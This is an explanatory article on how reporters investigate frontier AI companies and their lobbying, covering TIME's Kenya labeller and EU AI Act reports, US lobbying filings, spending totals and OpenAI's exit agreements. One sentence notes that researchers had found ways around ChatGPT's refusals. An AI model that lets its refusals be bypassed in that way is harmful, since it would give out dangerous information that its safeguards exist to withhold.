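# Journalism on AI risk and lobbying: how reporters investigate frontier AI companies and their influence on policy

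## What this reporting covers and who does it

Reporters who cover AI risk and lobbying investigate AI companies and their influence on public policy. Most of their work concerns frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their time. In 2026, these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Reporters examine whether a company does what it says, especially about safety, and what it asks of governments in private.

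OpenAI's pledge to its safety researchers illustrates the question about conduct. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a team studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's total budget never came close to the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. A promise that includes a number is unusually easy to test, but many safety commitments don't include one, so a company and its critics can argue indefinitely over whether they were kept.

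Requests to governments are harder to observe. Lobbying is direct contact with officials or lawmakers to influence a law, rule or decision, and much of it happens in private meetings and emails. Reporters learn about it through the filings that lobbyists must make by law, formal requests for government documents, or leaks, in which someone gives a reporter non-public material without authority to release it. The underlying concern is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Capture is difficult to prove because a company that got the rule it asked for may have persuaded the regulator to put its interests ahead of the public's or may have had the better argument, and the meeting minutes could look the same in both cases.

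### The outlets

General newsrooms have the widest readership. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (Filan, 2025), Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, says that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal now have reporters who cover AI, but that most coverage still comes from technology publications such as The Verge and Ars Technica. AI reporters tell him they would like to do far more than they have time for. He blames journalism's poor finances and the pace of the subject, since a newspaper needs time to build an AI desk. General outlets can produce in-depth work when they commit the time. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker report built on internal OpenAI documents, including notes by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. While at OpenAI, Amodei had pressed for a charter clause that would require the company to stop competing with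 a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and to give it OpenAI's resources.

Business and subscription outlets write for investors, executives and people who work in the industry. Hashim names The Information, a trade publication on technology, as doing a lot of AI reporting. Readers pay to know about deals, budgets and hires, so reporters at these outlets cultivate sources inside the companies, and a finding about safety may come out of a business story. Fortune's report on the missing computing power, for example, was about how a company divided up a scarce resource.

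Specialist newsletters are small. Transformer had a four-person newsroom and just over 11,000 subscribers in spring 2026. Its stated premise is that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to AI that will radically reshape it. Hashim thinks many journalists elsewhere treat such predictions as marketing. He calls their scepticism justified, given how often technologists have promised to change the world, but he believes the people making the predictions are sincere and would like reporters to work through what would follow if they are right. Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, covers the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics and AI. He and Hashim worked together on an article about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The article examined claims about the bill by the venture capital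 firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hashim calls those claims "very misleading". People were already arguing about them on Twitter, and he wanted a properly reported account.

An outlet's declared premise will affect which stories it chooses. When Hashim introduced his newsletter, Transformer, he wrote that he firmly believes AI needs regulation and sees no point in hiding his opinions. Readers can at least allow for a bias they know about. Both newsletters also disclose that they take money from funders with an interest in AI safety, which readers need to know.

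Watchdog groups also publish their own findings, and some work much like newsrooms. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington nonprofit, runs a news division called POGO Investigates, with written policies on ethics and editorial independence. For POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, Nick Schwellenbach added up federal lobbying disclosures, which anyone can check. He found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, nearly 60% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Schwellenbach quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, who says "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation, but also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. The spending totals can't show which of the two is closer to the truth. Corporate Europe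 Observatory, a research and campaign group in Brussels, does similar work on corporate lobbying of the European Union.

The Midas Project is closer to a campaign. It monitors AI companies, sets out to "counter corporate propaganda", and refuses direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and from their leaders. In June 2025 it released *The OpenAI Files*, a long report on OpenAI's governance and leadership, with the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), promised hundreds of sources and called OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant". Fortune (2025) described the report more calmly, as an attempt to raise awareness and propose a path towards responsible governance. An advocate's tone doesn't make a finding false, but a compilation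 is only as reliable as its items, so a reader who wants to rely on one of them has to check the original document or testimony.

### Working with a company's help, and without it

Some reporting depends on access that the company grants, such as interviews, office visits or briefings before an announcement. Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its model Astra. Brockman, who gave the interview before the announcement, talks about his early career, the launch of ChatGPT and the company's leadership crisis of 2023. Interviews like this put an executive's words on the record, so others can later compare them with events. But the company decides who speaks and when, and it can stop inviting a reporter whose work it dislikes.

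Accountability reporting doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. Reporters work from filings, court papers, internal documents and people who talk against their employer's wishes, and these sources are harder for the company to cut off. But former employees may have grievances, leaked documents are rarely a complete set, and an outsider may lack the context that would make an alarming memo look ordinary.

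Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), is an early example that used both methods. According to the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, no reporter had been inside the company before. Hao, who was early in her career, told Cadwalladr that OpenAI seemed just serious enough for a profile but not serious enough for the senior AI reporter. The profile opens with the kind of detail that access provides, a yearly employee vote on when artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) will arrive. Half the lab bet on 15 years or less.

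Hao spent three days in OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. Her main conclusion was that the company operated differently in private from how it presented itself, and that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of openness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted one of her more concrete findings, that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, the 2018 statement of its mission.

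Readers disagreed over how much she had shown. The profile was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site used by many people concerned about AI risk, in a thread titled *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. One participant linked approvingly to a tweet by Rao Kambhampati, a past president of the main scholarly society for AI, and paraphrased it as saying that the profile had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another agreed about the tone but defended two of the criticisms, that a lab with "Open" in its name leads people to expect openness and that OpenAI's announcements read like hype. Kambhampati had a point, at least about the central claim. A statement about a company's culture is a judgement based on many conversations, and no single fact could confirm or refute it. One personnel document would settle the claim that pay was linked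 to the charter, however.

The same thread shows how access can shape coverage. One commenter advised against trusting Hao in future. Another argued that criticising a journalist in public changes the incentives, because people become less willing to invite the writer of an uncharitable article or give that writer information. Hao kept reporting. In 2023 she and Charlie Warzel covered OpenAI for The Atlantic, and Justin Hendrix noted when he interviewed her that they had spoken to ten current and former employees. She told Big Think that by the time of her 2025 book on the company, it was not replying to her, apart from an oblique post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before publication.

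### TIME's report on data labellers in Kenya

TIME's January 2023 investigation is an example of the other method. OpenAI wanted to build a detector for toxic text into ChatGPT, and such a detector learns from examples that people have labelled. From November 2021 the company sent tens of thousands of passages, many describing sexual abuse and violence, to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who all asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods.

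The finding on pay is the best supported. Labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while the contracts had OpenAI paying Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. It did not say which jobs reached the top of that range. If Sama is right, "less than $2" does not describe everyone on the project. But the bottom of its range is only 14 cents above TIME's, so the reply does not refute the main finding that pay was low.

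The workers and Sama disagreed on other points. Three workers said managers expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama put the number at 70. Two said they could attend only group counselling sessions, which Sama said was incorrect. Perrigo printed both accounts, but readers can't tell which is correct without a work log or the counsellors' records.

In February 2022 Sama also collected images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project. Perrigo saw a billing document for 1,400 of them, priced at $787.50 in total. Some were categorized as "C4", OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI confirmed that it had received the batch, but said it had never intended to collect C4 material and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it had not opened the content in question, so it could not confirm what it contained. The delivery is therefore well established,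 but it is less clear who asked for what, because Sama maintained that OpenAI had sent additional instructions that referred to illegal categories.

Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, citing those instructions. The four workers said managers had instead blamed an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Perrigo had a message in which Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues, three days after that investigation appeared, that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits both accounts, since the image project fell in the same month.

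### What counts as proof

Reporters and sources agree on terms before they talk. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* defines these terms in a way close to common practice. A conversation is on the record by default, so the reporter may quote the source by name. On background, the reporter may quote the source but must identify them by an agreed description, such as "a former OpenAI employee". Off the record, the reporter may neither quote nor use the information unless it turns up separately from another source. Some reporters use different rules. Lynette Bye, a reporter on AI, takes "off the record" to mean that she will not write about what the person said, and she protects casual talk at social events by default. A source who assumes one reporter's definition while talking to another can misjudge what may be published.

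Transformer never attributes a press officer's quotation to "a source familiar". Companies also like to speak anonymously, and a reader could easily mistake a spokesperson's line for independent confirmation.

An unnamed source can be reliable, because the reporter knows who the person is and can check whether they were in a position to know. Readers can't check this themselves, so they have to judge by what the article says about how many sources there are, what they saw for themselves, why they want anonymity, and whether documents support them. Corroboration has to come from an independent source, so five employees who all heard a rumour from the same manager count as one source.

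Before publication, the reporter puts the criticisms to the company and reports its answer fairly. This right of reply protects the company and often improves the evidence. Perrigo got OpenAI's confirmation of the image delivery this way. A company's silence proves very little, since it may mean that the story is true, that a lawyer advised against commenting, or that nobody answered the email in time.

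These practices suggest a rough order of strength for the evidence, from strongest to weakest:

1. A record that the company made or has confirmed, such as a signed contract or a legally required filing, or an on-record admission against its own interest.
2. An internal document that a reporter has read but the company has not confirmed.
3. A named person's account of what he or she saw.
4. The accounts of several unnamed people with first-hand knowledge, where they agree and do not depend on one another.
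5. The account of a single unnamed person, or of several who repeat what they heard.
6. An inference from timing, money or motive, or an interested party's description of its opponent.

The ranking applies to individual claims, and one article can contain claims from every level. A record ranks at the top only for what it contains. A lobbying disclosure, for example, is strong evidence of how much a company spent but almost no evidence of what its lobbyists argued. A detailed denial backed by documents can lower the ranking of any claim, whether the denial comes from a company, a safety group or a newspaper. Fortune's report on the 20% pledge relies on the agreement of unnamed insiders. An internal record of how OpenAI allocated its chips would either make the report's claim much stronger or refute it.

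## Public records and lobbying disclosures

In many countries, reporters can file a records request, which is a formal demand under a freedom of information or access to documents law, for documents that a public body holds, including what companies have written to it. In the European Union, any resident can send one to the Commission, which drafts EU laws, or to the Parliament and the Council of national governments, which amend and adopt them. These institutions may withhold documents to protect, for example, a company's commercial interests or a decision not yet made. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers executive agencies but not Congress, so reporters there rely more on the reports that lobbyists must file by law.

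### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

In spring 2023 Sam Altman toured world capitals and called for global regulation of AI. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described what the company had told EU officials in private. TIME obtained the evidence through records requests to the European Commission.

The officials were working on the AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. Earlier drafts suggested that general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of tasks, were inherently high-risk. That would have covered GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and the image generator Dall-E 2.

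In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they asked for a clearer risk framework and worried that more systems would count as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page *White Paper*, which TIME later published in full. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, though it has capabilities that someone could put to high-risk uses. Under that reasoning, a firm that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would bear the duties and costs of compliance, and OpenAI would avoid most of them. Google and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had already pressed for the same division of responsibility.

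OpenAI also made specific requests, and several of them resemble what the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023.

| What OpenAI asked for in September 2022 | What Parliament approved, according to Perrigo |
|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No wording that makes them high-risk in themselves; a separate category, "foundation models", with fewer duties |
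| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and rely on labelling rules instead | The amendment does not appear |
| Exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then edits | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |
| Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first | No outcome given |

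Foundation models are powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. The text Parliament voted on would have required their providers to prevent illegal content, disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material, and assess risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had supported the new category. After the vote, Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments, and the Act changed again before they adopted it.

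### What the papers prove

There is little doubt about what OpenAI asked for, because the company wrote the White Paper itself and confirmed to TIME that it had commented on the draft. Most of its requests would have reduced its own duties, so "water down" is a fair if unfriendly description. The phrase fits the request about safety updates less well, because a provider that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it quickly.

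It is less clear whether the requests caused the changes. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, reviewed the White Paper for TIME and concluded that "they got what they asked for", which is accurate about the outcome. But OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the text that matched it came from Parliament, and Perrigo cites no document that connects the paper to the members who wrote that text. Google and Microsoft also wanted much the same result. ChatGPT came out between the White Paper and the vote, which gave lawmakers their own reasons to rethink how the Act should treat general-purpose models. Perrigo writes only that the lobbying "appears to have been a success".

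Better evidence of influence would be an email in which a lawmaker credits the company, or a passage of law copied almost word for word from a lobbyist's paper. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) cites an example of such copying. Investigate Europe, the Guardian and other outlets reported in April 2026 that Microsoft and the trade group DigitalEurope had sought a secrecy clause for data on the environmental impact of individual data centres. The clause in the final EU text differed from the industry's wording by only a couple of words. Officials clearly got the clause from the industry, though they might still have agreed with it on its merits.

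TIME also contrasted OpenAI's private requests with its public calls for regulation, but the two were only partly inconsistent. Altman's tour came eight months after the White Paper, and the regulation he proposed to the US Congress that May was a licence for the most powerful AI systems. Someone could sincerely want licences for those and still think that GPT-3 was not high-risk. Altman was also open about his dislike of the AI Act. In May he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then said that the company had no plans to leave. The public did not know, however, which clauses OpenAI wanted to change.

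Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, made a narrower and more defensible criticism. In the White Paper, OpenAI described its safety measures as "industry-leading" and appeared to suggest that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Leufer read this as OpenAI asking to be trusted to regulate itself. A company that already takes such measures should find it fairly easy to accept them as a legal minimum, although the high-risk label would have brought other duties too.

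### The case for answering officials' questions

OpenAI told TIME that, at the request of EU policymakers, it had explained how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience. It added that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

This is a reasonable defence. Few people outside the companies knew in 2022 how businesses were using large language models, and a legislator who bans or burdens a use without understanding it may do harm for no benefit. Perrigo's reporting supports the claim that officials wanted help. An unnamed Commission source with direct knowledge of the June 2022 meeting complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Officials could hardly object to receiving detailed proposals from the company after faulting it for offering too little.

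The same source said that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", but that its employees had not explicitly asked for lighter rules. Both claims rest on one unnamed person's recollection.

OpenAI wrote to the officials by invitation, but officials can't easily separate a company's expertise from its financial interest when both shape the same document. Chander thought OpenAI had talked about public benefit to hide its interest in weaker rules. The seven-page White Paper doesn't show whether that is true, because OpenAI might have sent the same text if its advice was sincere. Officials can protect themselves by checking a company's factual claims and by hearing from people with different interests. In March 2023, for instance, OpenAI told the Commission that it could adjust its AI to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances, but Perrigo pointed out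 that researchers had already found ways around ChatGPT's refusals.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which also works from documents released under access laws, focuses mainly on whom officials listen to. In February 2023, four months before TIME's report, it published a report on lobbying over the AI Act, which found that Google and Microsoft were lobbying to keep duties off general-purpose systems. It later worked with LobbyControl, a German watchdog, to investigate the Act's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps makers of general-purpose models comply with the law. According to Nemitz's summary of that investigation, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon shaped the code, and it ended up much weaker, with softer obligations on copyright and discrimination.

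Readers can check part of this by comparing the successive versions of the code that the drafters published. Meeting records and emails can show which companies got a hearing between versions, but only the drafters' own notes or testimony would show why they softened an obligation. Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, is also an open critic of OpenAI, and his article is an opinion piece. For example, he mentions Altman's threat to leave Europe but omits the retraction that TIME had reported.

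### What lobbyists must disclose

Records requests are slow, and reporters have to know what to ask for. Public registers help them work that out. The EU's Transparency Register covers organisations that lobby the EU institutions. Each entry lists the organisation's name, its goals, the EU proposals it follows, the number of people who lobby for it and its yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range. The Commission also publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. The register does not include the positions lobbyists argued or the documents exchanged, but a date and a name are often enough for a records request.

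The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025, is short enough to read line by line.

The report lists OpenAI as both filer and client, so it covers the company's own lobbying operation. When a company hires an outside firm, the firm files a separate report of its income from that client. OpenAI reported $890,000 in expenses. The law requires a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, and the figure is a total for the quarter, not broken down by subject.

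To describe the subjects of its lobbying, OpenAI chose three codes from a standard list, for the computer industry, copyright, and science and technology, and added a line of detail under each. Under copyright it wrote only "Artificial intelligence, copyright", without naming a bill or taking a position. A reporter could therefore write that OpenAI spent about $890,000 on federal lobbying in that quarter and that copyright was among the subjects. The filing doesn't support the claim that OpenAI spent $890,000 to weaken copyright law, because it doesn't show how much went to copyright or what OpenAI wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about later filings and recommends checking a company's public positions and the documents on the particular bill.

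For each subject, OpenAI also had to name the government bodies it contacted and the lobbyists involved. Two lobbyists, Meghan Dorn and Matt Rimkunas, handled copyright, and they contacted only the House and Senate. All four of the company's lobbyists worked on science and technology, and the bodies contacted on that subject included the White House and the departments of Commerce and Labor. Both departments are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter could request their emails with the four lobbyists from October to December 2025 and perhaps find out what OpenAI wanted.

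Some companies give more detail. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and named three bills. One was the AI OVERWATCH Act, on which it listed export controls and "model distillation", the practice of training one model on another's output. It also listed military procurement, "supply chain risk" and acceptable use policy, which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic listed Congress and the White House as the bodies it lobbied, but not the Pentagon. The company and the Pentagon may well have been talking through lawyers or contract staff, whose conversations do not necessarily count as lobbying.

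Reporters learn more by comparing one quarter's filing with the next. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, Anthropic named twelve numbered bills and added the Commerce and Treasury departments to its contacts. Most of the bills carry the same note, "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", so a reader can't tell which ones the company supported.

In its first-quarter report, Anthropic listed three new lobbyists with their past government jobs. Benjamin Merkel, for example, had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. In the next report, the space beside all three names is blank, so a reporter who looked only at that report might conclude that none of them had worked in government.

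### Adding up the totals

Newsrooms and campaign groups add up hundreds or thousands of these filings, and their results depend heavily on what they count. POGO's total for the third quarter of 2026 covers only three companies. Among the wider counts for 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* totals money, while *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts people. Truthout gives figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics.

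| Source | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| POGO | About $7.5 million, July to September 2026 | Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia on all subjects | All other companies |
| Bloomberg Government | Almost $130 million, 2025 | Income of outside lobbying firms, from filings that contain an AI keyword | Lobbying that companies do and report themselves |
| Tanglis and O'Grady | 3,570 people, 2025 | Lobbyists who reported work on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once | Work that filers describe in vaguer terms |
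| OpenSecrets, in Truthout | 774 organisations, 2025 | Clients whose lobbyists reported work on AI | How much of the work concerned AI |

Even the smallest of these counts is hard to reproduce. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the three companies' own filings for the quarter ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). The total was $5.79 million, well short of POGO's $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the companies harder to compare with each other, but it can't explain why the same three numbers would produce two different totals.

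Fees to outside lobbying firms are a more likely explanation for the gap. POGO reported a rise of 22% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the sums for that quarter in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) come to only $4.42 million. The gap is about $1.7 million in both quarters, as one would expect if POGO had added the fees of outside firms on steady retainers. This is an inference from arithmetic, and POGO's calculations could disprove it. If it is right, and if the companies' own totals already include what they paid those firms, POGO counted some of the money twice. The companies' own figures also show a larger rise in spending, 31% rather than 22%.

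Figures for Anthropic alone show a similar gap. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic's spending in the last two quarters of 2025 at $1.18 million and $1.1 million. LegiList, a website that tabulates the filings, shows $1.01 million and $840,000 for the same quarters. Its table lists the second quarter of 2025 twice, with an original report of $910,000 and an amended one of $920,000, so adding up the column double-counts that quarter.

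By either method, all three companies set their own lobbying spending records in the third quarter of 2026, but they were not the industry's biggest spenders. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

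Bloomberg's $130 million total overcounts AI lobbying in some ways and undercounts it in others. Its reporters searched outside firms' filings for a long list of terms, including "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". Lobbying firms don't have to divide their income by subject, so a firm that spent most of a quarter on a client's taxes and mentioned AI once could add its whole fee to the total. The total leaves out everything that companies reported in their own filings, such as OpenAI's $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025. It also leaves out fees for advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its message on AI, but the firm is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne and so discloses nothing about the work. Bloomberg Government explained most of this in a note on its methods. Three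 months into the following year's filings, its article *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) opened by stating, without these caveats, that "AI lobbying" had reached $130 million.

Public Citizen's figure of 3,570 people has the same two problems. They make up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022, but a lobbyist who reported AI once in the year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that these lobbyists also work on many other subjects. One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now". If so, the count measures how far AI has spread through the economy as well as how hard people are lobbying over it. According to Truthout, companies helped drive up the numbers in the late 2010s by rebranding their existing analytics and automation as AI.

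The count would also miss a lobbyist who worked on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form, as well as consultants who represent data centre companies before electricity regulators. Different search terms probably explain part of why Public Citizen found more than 1,000 clients and OpenSecrets only 774. OpenSecrets also counted more than 3,500 reports that mention AI, a figure easily confused with Public Citizen's 3,500 lobbyists.

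A simpler method is to count everyone a company employs to lobby. Fortune (2026) reported such a count from Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. In the first quarter of 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) together had 307 lobbyists, including 86 at Meta. Public Citizen had found 55 people lobbying on AI for Meta in 2025. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that a headline count of "AI companies' lobbyists" can include many people whose work has little to do with AI.

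Public Citizen calculated that 82% of AI lobbying assignments in 2025, counting each lobbyist once per client, were for companies or their trade groups. But corporate clients disagree with one another. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright from AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia did. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter regulation of AI, while OpenAI has pushed to stop US states from passing their own AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026), an AFP story. Brendan Steinhauser's claim to POGO that all the money opposes regulation is therefore too strong, though it may be true of most of the money. The totals exclude campaign donations, which companies and their executives report separately or, in some cases, not at all.

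European totals need the same care. The AFP story also cites an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in the EU, 55% more than in 2021. That figure covers the whole industry and every subject from AI to online advertising, and any total based on the Transparency Register's cost bands is approximate.

### A promise to share documents

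Access laws apply to public bodies, so a private company can usually refuse a reporter's request. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, was unusual because it had promised in its US tax filings from the start that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules.

After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, WIRED asked the company for key documents it had promised to disclose to the public, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* recounts. The conflict-of-interest rules were of particular interest because they could have shown how much control the new board had over dealings such as Altman's personal investments in several AI startups and a maker of nuclear reactors. OpenAI provided only a financial statement that left out most of its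 operations. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company followed industry standards and had not publicly distributed other internal documents since 2022.

WIRED could prove from OpenAI's own statements, in the old tax reports and Felix's answer, that the policy had changed, but not that the company had something to hide. If Felix's date is right, OpenAI changed the policy at least ten months before the board crisis, so the crisis was not the reason. The contents of the documents remained unknown, and WIRED had no right of appeal, whereas TIME could have appealed if the Commission had refused its request.

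## Leaked documents and former employees

OpenAI could refuse when WIRED asked for documents the company had once promised to share. An insider can give a reporter the same kind of material without the company's consent, and companies use contracts to discourage this. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even with true and public facts. In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote about OpenAI's own contracts after former employees leaked them to her.

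### OpenAI's exit agreements

That month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the safety team to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power. Leike's first public statement was "I resigned". Several days later, he added that he thought the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety. Other former employees stayed silent, and outsiders speculated about why.

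Piper offered an explanation on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

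OpenAI did not reply before publication, but a spokesperson wrote afterwards that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this differed from the policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

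The next day Sam Altman confirmed on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

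Piper's second article appeared in Vox on 22 May. This time she had hundreds of pages of documents, and she published the most important ones.

| Document | Main terms | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a departing employee | Sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep vested equity | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong silence, in return for equity the employee had already earned | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
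| Incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, April 2023 | Vested equity disappears without a signed release; OpenAI decides who may sell | Altman |

The leaked emails showed how OpenAI applied these terms. In two cases, departing employees had seven days to sign their exit papers. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California lawyer and one of four employment law experts Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Another former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he would be unable to sell it.

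According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting the same day. OpenAI then apologised, promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Those who had negotiated a similar promise from OpenAI were therefore still bound by their own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released a majority of its past employees. CNBC also saw the memo, in which OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

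### What a leaver stood to lose

Startups often pay employees partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. Usually nothing vests for the first year, and then the first 25% does (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI dropped that waiting period in December 2025.

Suppose a company grants a new researcher equity worth $4 million, which vests over four years. If she leaves after two, she has earned $2 million and loses the other $2 million, as she would at almost any startup. Under OpenAI's exit terms, she could also lose the $2 million she had earned unless she promised never to criticise the company, and she would get nothing new in return for that promise.

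Daniel Kokotajlo's position was similar. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated in a forum thread that it made up at least 85% of what his family owned. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 without it. Both are rough because OpenAI equity had no public market price.

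The stake was also growing in value. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that employees could sell shares that December at a price in line with a $157 billion valuation. If Kokotajlo's equity rose at the same rate, its value would have grown from $2 million to almost $4 million in seven months.

Employees of a private company can't sell their equity on a stock exchange, so they have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. OpenAI's staff held "profit participation units", which Sherwood News describes as a claim on profits rather than ordinary shares. Someone shut out of every tender offer would have to wait for profits that might never come. OpenAI could therefore make a critic's equity almost worthless for years while truthfully saying that it had taken nothing back.

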